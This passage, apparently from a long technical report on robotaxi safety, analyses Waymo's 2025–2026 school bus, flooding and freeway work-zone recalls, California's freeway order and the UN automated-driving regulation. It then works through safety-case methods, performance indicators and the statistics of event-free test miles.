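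The software stopped the car and waited for an agent's approval, as Koopman recommended after the Cruise collision, but the agent was mistaken. The hotfix could not have prevented this because it concerns how the software ranks its own reasons for moving. Possible remedies include giving the agent a clearer view, requiring a second opinion before the car passes a bus, or making the car wait longer before it requests approval.

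Sorting the incidents by cause leaves many of them unexplained.

| Incident | Public evidence about the cause | Same cause as in the recall? |
|---|---|---|
| First known event, 22 September 2025 | Waymo's analysis | Yes |
| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's analysis | Yes, according to Waymo |
| Atlanta, 22 September | Waymo says the car could not see the lights and stop sign | Probably not |
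| At least seven other Austin violations by 14 November | None | Unclear |
| Austin, 1 December | None | Unclear |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Remote agent's wrong answer | No |
| Austin, 14 January and 25 March | None | Unclear |

Seven of the district's 19 citations have no published cause if all 12 citations that Waymo links to the recall came from Austin. If some came from elsewhere, the number is higher.

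In Atlanta, the car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus and then drove around its front, close to students who were getting off. The Washington Times (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that the car approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, the car lacked information that the recalled software had but used incorrectly. The first known event in the recall report has the same date as the Atlanta incident, but Waymo does not give its location. The car in that event slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped.

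### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers" (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). He said its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and pointed to the more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, a number the district had since reduced.

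Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. The district's transport director said this happened 10,000 to 12,000 times a year before the camera programme and happens a little over 7,000 times a year now, and attributed the decline to fewer repeat offenders. In the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

The totals do not show who drives better, because human drivers also meet far more stopped buses. If the 7,000 violations were spread over 36 school weeks, there were about 190 a week, and Waymo's autumn average of 1.5 a week was 0.8 percent of that. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin. Waymo has not published that share. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of stopped school buses each Waymo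 car had encountered, which would supply one of the two numbers needed to calculate it.

Even a favourable answer would not settle the dispute, because the two sides apply different standards. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses when it decided on the recall, and the company treats the question as one of comparative risk. The district asked Waymo to comply with the law and to keep its cars away from school buses until it could guarantee compliance. No amount of testing can support a literal guarantee. But Waymo knew of a specific fault shared by every car with the release, and it could have taken them all off the road at bus times with one decision, which a city cannot do with careless human drivers. A pause from 30 October, when Waymo decided on the hotfix, until the end of the rollout would probably have prevented the five violations that followed its letter.

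### The federal investigations in 2026

The district reported another violation on 25 March 2026, which the NTSB added to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin incidents.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, states that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes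 the filing, reports that NHTSA closed its original investigation in favour of the new one and that the total number of incidents is not public.

The finding suggests that the problem was larger than Austin's figures indicate. The district counted 19 violations before the end of the rollout and only a handful afterwards, so a majority after that date implies that many incidents came from other places or from Waymo's own records. The majority could fall after the fix even if the cars had improved. For example, with 20 incidents in 12 school weeks before the fix and 30 in 35 school weeks after it, most would come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about half. If the fleet also met buses more often in the later period, the rate per encounter would have fallen further.

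In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Not every incident leads to a citation, because citations depend on a camera or an officer, and the first known event in the recall report did not lead to one. The period also includes the summer holidays.

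In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman thinks the December recall did not fully address the issue. The January incident supports his view if the issue is cars passing school buses, but it is not evidence against the hotfix itself. To judge the hotfix, NHTSA would need to know how many of the later incidents began when a car's software classified the car as being in the bus's way.

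## Waymo on flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo kept its cars running at school bus times while it corrected that fault. When its cars drove into floodwater and freeway construction zones in 2026, it narrowed the ODD before working on the software. An operator can narrow an ODD within hours, whereas new software takes weeks to write, test and install. But the narrower ODD protects people only if the cars stay inside it, and some limits are much easier to enforce than others.

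### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be impassable, and the car slowed but kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing to recall 3,791 vehicles. This happened in San Antonio during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

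A novelty detector would have added little here, because the software had already flagged the water. The fault was in how the software responded, as in Uber's Tempe crash. Wrongly specified behaviour fits best among the five kinds of source that the Cruise collision illustrated.

Waymo does not explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it, or why the recall concerns only faster roads. One possible reason is that most standing water is shallow, and a car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind. Slowing down first is sensible if the car can still stop before reaching the water. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 7 metres from 20 mph. A slower car therefore has more time to reassess the water or ask a person, but it must then stop if the water still looks impassable.

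On the day of the event, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation", or ODD, for all 3,791 vehicles. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

NHTSA lists these limits as an interim remedy in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, and requires an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo was still developing that remedy at the time.

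That same month, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. Some of those streets may have been slower roads that the April limits did not cover, or the weather controls may have missed the flooding; public accounts do not establish which. Either way, Waymo had to replace a limit on certain roads in certain weather with a much broader one.

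### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

Waymo's freeway limits changed several times during the year. The entries below up to June come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Most later entries come from two press accounts of a November filing: Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

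| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on driverless freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts it until operational changes are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts it again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs the software remedy | It begins to resume on 25 June |
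| September | Waymo adds freeway service in Austin | It expands |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | Waymo narrows the ODD on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane events | Waymo adds further limits on 10 and 11 November |
| 11 November | California issues an order | It stops throughout the state |
| 17 November | Waymo announces a pause | It stops in every market |

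Press reports call the November pause the second of the year, a count that excludes the April restriction. The filing does not specify the area that restriction covered, so Bay Area cars may have continued to use freeways while it was in force.

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the ramp closure signs. Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have learned of them before the cars set off. Its first correction included better awareness of closures. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. Elliot Slade, a passenger during one of the May incidents, told CBS News that the car sped up even though there were construction signs and lights, and police in the distance. He said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

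Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The two can combine, as in a simplified planner that picks the action with the lowest penalty. Suppose staying beside a merging truck has a penalty of 10, and moving into another lane has a penalty of 100 multiplied by the probability the software assigns to that lane being closed. The planner will then change lanes whenever that probability is below 10%, even if the lane is in fact closed.

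| Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty for a closed lane | Expected cost of entering | Does the car enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | No |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | No |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | Yes |

In the middle two rows, either better recognition or a higher penalty would keep the car out of the lane. In the last row, the software rates the lane as so likely to be open that even the higher penalty doesn't keep the car out. A change of priority could help with school buses, which the cars usually recognised, but it helps much less with a closure that the software barely detects.

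Waymo's original freeway filing, dated 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them and a lower speed when the car detects that it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that has entered a zone.

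A car that misses the first few cones may still recognise the closure once it is beside machinery, and the lower speed then reduces the danger to workers. The lower speed does not help if the software never recognises the closure.

### When freeway driving resumed

According to Waymo's filing, the company began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car received the remedy. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) puts it on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

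Neither the filing nor the press reports specify which trips they cover. The filing may cover all driverless freeway trips, including those in empty cars, while the press reports may cover only rides open to the public. That would explain the 34-day gap, since operators commonly test without paying passengers before reopening a service, but Waymo has not confirmed it. The earlier date is the relevant one for the risk to road workers, because an empty car can also hit them.

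### Closed lanes again in the autumn

The remedy did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. Rivers reports that Waymo's filing for recall 26E086 lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Tiền Phong reports that cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked the lanes in the first eight events, and that cones marked the construction area in the last three.

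On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the ODD to make its cars less likely to reach closed freeway lanes, but three cars entered a closure three days later.

Accounts differ on the date of the best-known entry, in which three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. California's DMV dated it to 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the filing's date of 9 November. One of the dates may be wrong, or cars may have entered closures on both days, with the earlier entry among the filing's first eight events. If the only Burlingame entry was on 5 November, the DMV's main example came before Waymo's new limit and is not evidence that the limit failed, though the filing's 9 November events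 still are.

The day after the Burlingame entry, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was using its cars to hold back all the traffic behind them so that it could clear debris. Freedom Bunker describes a video in which the Waymo speeds past stopped traffic and tries to drive around the patrol cars. It stayed back only after several officers blocked its path with their cruisers.

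A traffic break is hard to anticipate because it is not on any construction schedule and may have no cones or signs. The June remedy may not have covered traffic breaks. Waymo's filing describes an improved response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", and a police car clearing debris from an open freeway does not meet that condition. Waymo may have made other changes that the filing leaves out.

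### The California order

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driving without a person behind the wheel on any freeway in the state. The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. The DMV found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to the May events.

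The DMV had adopted new rules on 28 April that let it impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, according to Freedom Bunker. In 2023, it had suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. With a targeted restriction, the DMV can remove one part of a company's ODD and leave the rest in service, so it can act on a specific fault without judging the whole system unsafe. The new rules also let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, which gives the state another record to compare with the company's own.

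Waymo extended the pause beyond California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that before the pause, Waymo had allowed freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas. All five could share the faulty software, so stopping only in California would have left road workers elsewhere exposed to the fault.

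Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The interim remedy is to keep them off freeways. Waymo was still working on a final remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Whether the same cause returned

The public record does not show whether the autumn events had the same cause as those in May. Tiền Phong's account of the November filing describes failures to recognise closures correctly, which resembles one of the two causes given in June. But several different faults could produce such failures. The software may have lacked examples of a certain kind of closure, a later update may have made it worse at recognising closures, or the planner may have overridden a correct but uncertain warning.

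Rivers's account of the filing lists no events before 1 October, although freeway driving had resumed months earlier. This gap seems unlikely to be chance. Suppose the 11 autumn events happened at only five separate closures in 40 days. The same rate would produce an average of eight such closures in the 64 days from 29 July to the end of September. If they occurred independently, the chance of none would be e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000.

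So the rate probably changed, but not necessarily because the software did. Freeway trips may have been scarce in August, Austin joined in September, and crews may have closed more lanes in the autumn. Waymo may also have counted only events from 1 October onwards. Outsiders cannot distinguish between these explanations without knowing how many closures the cars passed each month.

Waymo's engineers can do better by running two software releases on recordings from both periods. Suppose that the June release passes the May recordings, as a successful remedy should. The release that failed in November could then produce any of these results:

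| June release on the November recordings | November release on the May recordings | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The remedy never covered this kind of closure |
| Passes | Passes | A later update introduced a new fault |
| Passes | Fails | A later update undid the remedy |
| Fails | Fails | A later update undid the remedy, which had also been incomplete |

The correction depends on the result. The first requires new training data or rules for the missing kind of closure. The second and third suggest a problem in the release process. A regression test on the May recordings would have caught the third but might have missed the second. Replay is reliable enough for this test because the software decides whether to enter the lane while the recorded view is still accurate.

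They should replay each recording several times with small changes to speed and timing, because a software release that enters a closed lane one time in ten would usually pass a single replay.

### A stop signal that the car forgot

Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, on the same day, also covering 4,488 vehicles. It stems from a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The car recognised an officer's signal to stop and stopped, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove on and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

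According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. The company identified no other crash with this cause.

This was mainly a failure of memory. The relevant evidence was in earlier images, so a detector that processed only the current image would have detected an ordinary, empty intersection when the car began to move. DLR's catalogue of traffic snapshots has a similar limitation.

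The obvious correction is to keep the instruction in force after the officer disappears from view, but engineers must also decide when it expires. If it lasts ten seconds, a long line of lorries can take longer than that to pass. If it never expires, the car will keep waiting after the officer has left. A safer rule would release the car only when an officer waves it on or a remote assistant confirms that nobody is directing traffic any more. Remote assistants can also be wrong, as in the January school bus incident.

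Waymo began updating the cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. A temporary ODD limit would have been hard to enforce, because police direct traffic wherever a signal fails or a crash blocks the road.

### What keeps a car inside its ODD

A limit in the ODD takes effect only if another part of the system detects the excluded condition, and that part can fail.

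| Limit | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No freeways | The map and the car's position | The map is wrong, or a detour leads onto a ramp |
| No fast roads in heavy rain | Weather data and the map | The flood outlasts the rain or forms where the data show little |
| No planned lane closures | A construction schedule added to the map | A crew starts early, or the schedule omits the closure |
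| No unplanned lane closures | The car's own perception | The software does not recognise the closure |
| No intersections under police direction | The car's own perception and memory | The software misses or forgets the officer |

The "no freeways" restriction is the easiest to enforce because freeways have fixed locations. The software can exclude them when it plans the route, before the car has to interpret anything on the road.

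A weather limit uses weather as an indirect sign of a hazard, so it has a detection rate and a false alarm rate like any novelty detector. Suppose a city has 200 hours of heavy rain a year, and its fast roads are flooded for 20 hours, including four after the rain has stopped. A rule that keeps cars off those roads during heavy rain would suspend driving there for 184 hours without a flood and still miss four flooded hours. Extending the rule for a few hours after each storm could cover those four hours, but it would also keep cars off the roads for longer.

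An operating limit that excludes closed lanes is circular if the car has to enforce it alone, because the software must recognise a closure to stay out of it, and that recognition failed. Construction schedules can help with planned closures such as those in Phoenix, but they would not have revealed the traffic break on Interstate 280.

The operator then has to exclude something broader that it can identify reliably. Waymo's experience in November fits this pattern. Its limit on reaching closed lanes failed within three days, and it then excluded freeways altogether. The broader limit keeps cars away from every freeway closure, but it also rules out the freeway driving that was going well. Engadget notes that losing freeways could change the length and cost of rides.

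A large fleet can make a narrower limit work better by sharing information. If the first car to enter a closure reports it, the operator can block that stretch of road on every other car's map within minutes. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May. This method could have kept as many as six of them out if they had all come to the same place one after another, but the filing does not give their locations or times. The method also needs some sign that the first car made a mistake, such as a call from a passenger, a police report or cones on both sides of the car.

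Conditions can also change during a trip. A car can avoid freeways from the start, but a storm may begin when hundreds of cars are already on them. Those cars need a way to leave safely, since they can cause a new problem if they all stop where they are. CBS News lists robotaxis shutting down during a San Francisco power outage among Waymo's earlier difficulties.

### Imminent hazard and crash statistics

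Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its fleet has 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analyses federal data and finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. These figures and a finding of imminent hazard can both be correct.

The crash statistics give the fleet's average crash rate across all its driving, but the DMV had to decide whether a known, recurring behaviour was too dangerous to continue while Waymo corrected it.

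An average can hide a serious local risk. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 20 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 400, or 95 percent fewer. If the robotaxis also enter 100 closed lanes over that distance and one entry seriously injures a worker, that raises the total to 21, which is still about 95 percent fewer. Yet road workers may face much greater danger from robotaxis than from other traffic.

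The statistics are also a weak guide to freeway safety. Waymo's public freeway service began only in November 2025, so the 170 million miles in the company's comparison, reported in the Los Angeles Times article on the flood recall, were probably driven mostly on slower streets. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, so a good record on city streets does not show what would happen if a car hit someone in a freeway work zone.

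Eleven closed-lane events without a collision are too few to show that such entries are harmless. If the events were independent, the true chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 24 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Three happened on the same day and may have involved the same closure, which weakens the evidence further.

The order has drawbacks that the DMV's finding does not measure. Some passengers will take human-driven cars instead, and others will ride on surface streets, which have more intersections and pedestrians. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on open freeways, removing them could increase total crashes. Nobody outside the company can estimate the net effect without separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets.

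The case for the order is still strong because the fault had returned after a software fix, the people at risk were workers who had not chosen to ride in the cars, and Waymo could continue most of its service. But the finding does not show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at avoiding closed lanes, since the DMV's public statements give no comparable rate for people.

### Evidence for reopening the freeways

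The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to CBS News, the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The published conditions do not specify a number of event-free miles.

Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. This protects road workers but makes the results harder to interpret. A good specialist will take over before the car enters a closed lane, so the log won't show the car entering even if the software was about to drive in. Engineers therefore need to examine the path the software had planned when the specialist took over, or simulate what it would have done next. They can count each planned path into a closed lane as a failure. These should outnumber actual entries because specialists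 will have prevented some.

They also need to count closures rather than just miles. A million miles on open freeways would provide almost no evidence about this fault, and seven cars passing the same row of cones provide much less than seven different work zones. Traffic breaks are probably too rare for Waymo to rely on chance encounters, so it would have to stage them on a closed road, varying the number of police cars, their lights and their positions.

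## Revising the safety case under the UN regulation and industry standards

California's order requires Waymo to prove that its corrections work before its cars return to freeways without a person behind the wheel, but does not specify how. A United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which governments voted for in 2026, makes the safety case the main evidence for approving a vehicle and requires the manufacturer to keep checking that case against events on the road.

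### Two votes and a six-month wait

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted the text on 24 June 2026. It voted twice because two international agreements with different members cover the subject. Members of the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, can sell a vehicle approved in one member country in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition, and were among 13 members that voted to add the same rules to it.

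The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted and take effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object in that time. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the start within about a month of the vote, which conflicts with the notice.

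The version under the 1998 Agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is not directly binding. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give the forum written reasons if it cannot.

### What the manufacturer must show

The law firm Sidley describes the January draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for handling risk from the vehicles' development through their use on the road. Internal and external auditors check this system. The manufacturer must define the ODD by geography, road type, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. It must then present a safety case arguing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, with evidence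 from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

The performance requirements are broad. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task. WAM adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The draft sets no numerical limits for any of these requirements.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts such general requirements with specific ones, such as the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead under an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping. An engineer can test for that distance in many scenarios and record a pass or fail each time. For a general requirement, the manufacturer has to choose the relevant scenarios, show how the system responds and argue that the response is good enough. The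 manufacturer therefore has to propose and defend a figure for how many closed lanes a robotaxi may enter, because the UN text does not set one.

The authority that grants the approval judges that defence. According to Sidley, it assesses whether the test environments and evidence are suitable, and it may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether authorities that only accept another country's approvals need the same competence. The British representative answered that the requirement applies only to authorities that grant approvals, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Small countries can therefore avoid hiring machine-learning specialists, but one authority's poor judgement can put a vehicle on sale in dozens of countries. An authority can withdraw an approval it has granted. Running a robotaxi service in a particular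 city usually requires separate permission.

### What the manufacturer must report

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. Each vehicle must also carry a protected data recorder with a standard output format, so the authority can examine an event without relying entirely on the manufacturer's summary.

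Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records that the guidance accompanying the rules provides separate templates for short-term and periodic reports. Manufacturers therefore report urgent events sooner, while the periodic reports can show trends.

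Reportable events need not involve a crash. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* covers performance limitations that affect the system's ability to drive within its declared ODD and present an unreasonable risk. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone would seem to qualify. But if the operator has already excluded closed lanes from the ODD, as Waymo tried to do in November, this wording may not cover the event. The drafters were preparing separate examples for operation outside the ODD. These need to be strict, because otherwise an operator could reduce its reportable events by narrowing the written ODD while its cars continue to drive outside it.

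Reporting also covers the organisation around the car. Another proposal for the guidance lists failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions as an example of a reportable maintenance problem. A further proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, separates indicators for the vehicle from indicators for the safety management system, and allows corrective actions to address either. Both kinds of action are needed, because retraining the driving model would not correct a remote assistant's wrong answer, such as the one in Austin in January.

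### Approval in Europe and recalls in the United States

The European Union already approves driverless vehicles under its own regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which also requires a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. A European authority examines the evidence before a manufacturer can sell the vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal official has to accept a safety case before the vehicles go on sale. NHTSA's main power is to investigate suspected defects and compel recalls afterward.

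In Waymo's school bus case, 79 days passed between the first known event and the recall report. NHTSA could have learned of the problem sooner under a duty to report occurrences, if passing a school bus without hitting anyone counted as reportable. But American recall reports are public, and almost everything known about the faults behind Waymo's school bus, flood and freeway incidents comes from them. The UN guidance addresses confidentiality and publication, and outsiders may learn less about a fault in Europe than they would from an American recall, even though the European authority knows more.

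Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until 31 July 2027, according to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. Guidance on behaviour after a crash might have drawn attention to Cruise's pull-over rule before the 2023 collision, but companies would be free to ignore the guidance.

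### The standards that supply the method

The UN rules require a safety case but do not specify how to build one. Developers can take much of the method from industry standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, covers the period after release in its section on the operation phase. The developer has to plan field monitoring before release and decide who will evaluate what it finds. An incident, a new traffic law, a new type of road marking or an unexpected use of the vehicle can start an evaluation. If the evaluation shows an unreasonable risk, the developer returns to the earlier steps of analysis, design and testing, and may need to restrict the function in the meantime. When a discovery moves a scenario from "unknown" to "known", the developer therefore also has to reconsider whether the remaining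 risk is acceptable.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped to write, concerns the safety case itself. It lists topics the argument has to address and calls for an independent assessment. It also introduced safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the case. For example, the number of emergency stops per 1,000 miles becomes an SPI when someone ties it to the claim that the car brakes without cause at most once in that distance. If the measured rate exceeds one, the claim is false or in doubt and somebody has to act.

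Some SPIs count harm, such as crashes and injuries, and others measure warning signs. The European Commission tested two warning-sign SPIs on SHRP2, an American collection of recordings of everyday driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. An SPI's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

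An SPI has to measure what its claim is about, and neither indicator does this for closed lanes. A lane that a road crew has emptied has a large gap ahead and no vehicle to collide with, so the car would score very well on both indicators as it drove towards the workers.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same thinking to machine learning in road vehicles. It calls for engineers to specify, check and maintain datasets, much as they would mechanical parts, and to argue that the learned component meets its safety requirements, including after deployment. Under ISO 21448, a developer might record that its cars fail at road closures marked only by police cars. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer would also ask why the training data specification didn't include such closures.

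### A traffic break in a small safety case

The following argument is invented and far shorter than a real one. An operator claims that its robotaxis do not endanger people working in closed freeway lanes, and supports this with three further claims.

| Supporting claim | Assumption | Evidence | Indicator and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The car's route avoids planned closures | Road agencies publish them in time | A comparison of the schedule with closures found on the road | Planned closures missing from the map: at most 1 in 100 |
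| B. The car recognises other closures and stays out | Cones, signs or barriers mark every closure | 1,500 test encounters without an entry | Entries: at most 1 in 500 closures. Closures without such marks: none |
| C. A car that enters anyway slows to a safe speed | It recognises the markings once it is inside | Closed-course tests | Cars still above 25 mph after five seconds: none |

One evening, police cars hold back traffic so that a crew can clear debris from the road. There are no cones or signs. A robotaxi drives around the police cars and passes the crew at speed, but hits nobody.

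A single unmarked closure exceeds the zero threshold of the second indicator for claim B and shows that the assumption is false. An indicator that counted only injuries would not have changed. The 1,500 encounters are still recorded correctly, but all of them had cones, signs or barriers, so claim B has no support for unmarked closures. Claim C also loses its support, because the car had no markings to recognise. Claim A still holds because it never covered unplanned closures like this one. The main claim depends on all three claims, so it is no longer supported.

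The operator could rewrite claim B to cover only marked closures. That would make B true again, but the main claim would no longer follow from it, because people also work behind police cars. The safety case would then need another measure, such as a rule that the car never passes a police vehicle that is blocking traffic. The operator could also take the cars off freeways, which would replace claims B and C with a simpler claim about the map.

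If the operator retrains its perception software and changes its planner, it has to redo most of the evidence.

| Evidence | Still usable? | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the construction schedule | Yes | None, if route planning is unchanged |
| List of hazards | Incomplete | Look for other closures without markings, such as a crew member waving a flag |
| Training data | Incomplete | Collect or stage unmarked closures |
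| 1,500 test encounters | Only for the old software | Repeat all of them and add unmarked closures |
| Closed-course tests of slowing down | Only for the old software | Repeat them and add tests with police cars alone |

The fourth row is easily forgotten. Engineers will naturally concentrate on police cars, but retraining may have changed how the software responds to cones.

A single event was enough to disprove the assumption here because the assumption covered every closure. One event may not disprove a claim about a rate. If the operator had claimed at most one entry per million miles and its cars had driven half a million, at least one entry would occur by chance about 39 percent of the time even if the true rate were at the claimed limit. Three or more would occur only about 1.4 percent of the time. It helps to attach an indicator to each important assumption as well as to the outcome,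 because evidence that an assumption is false can appear long before the accident rate exceeds its limit.

The trace also relies on checking recognition and planning separately, which is harder with a single network such as Tesla's. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider whether such end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and lists reproducing a failure and finding its root cause among the difficulties. The operator of such a system could still test whether the car stays out of closures, but would find it harder to show which claim had failed.

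### How many quiet miles a claim needs

Suppose the operator has made its corrections and wants to reopen the freeways. Its cars drive n miles without entering a closure. If entries happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none is

P(no events) = e^(−λn)

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

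λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To support a claim that the rate is below one per million miles, the operator therefore needs about three million miles without an event. One event raises the total to 4.7 million miles, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Deaths happen on American roads a little more than once per 100 million miles, so by the same formula, the operator needs well over 200 million miles without a death to support a claim of a lower rate.

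A system that meets the target will often fail this test. If its true rate is half the limit, the chance of completing three million miles without an event is only 22 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about one event in 28 million miles, nearly 30 times better than the claim. An operator should decide the length of the test before it starts. If the operator keeps testing until the system completes three million consecutive miles without an event, and ignores earlier events, even a poor system will pass eventually.

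The miles also have to come from unchanged software. Say the fleet drives 200,000 freeway miles a week, so the test takes 15 weeks, but the company issues a new release every five weeks. Each release then covers only a million miles, and even with no events its rate could be as high as three per million. Combining three releases gives three million miles without an event, but this bounds only their average rate, and the latest release could be worse than that average. To count the older miles in full, the operator must assume that the new release is at least as safe in the relevant respect. That assumption was false for Waymo's August 2025 release, which was less safe around school buses than earlier software.

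Freezing the software for 15 weeks is possible but has a cost, since any other fault the company finds in that time has to wait or restart the count. A better approach is to split the rate into two parts:

entries per mile = closures per mile × entries per closure

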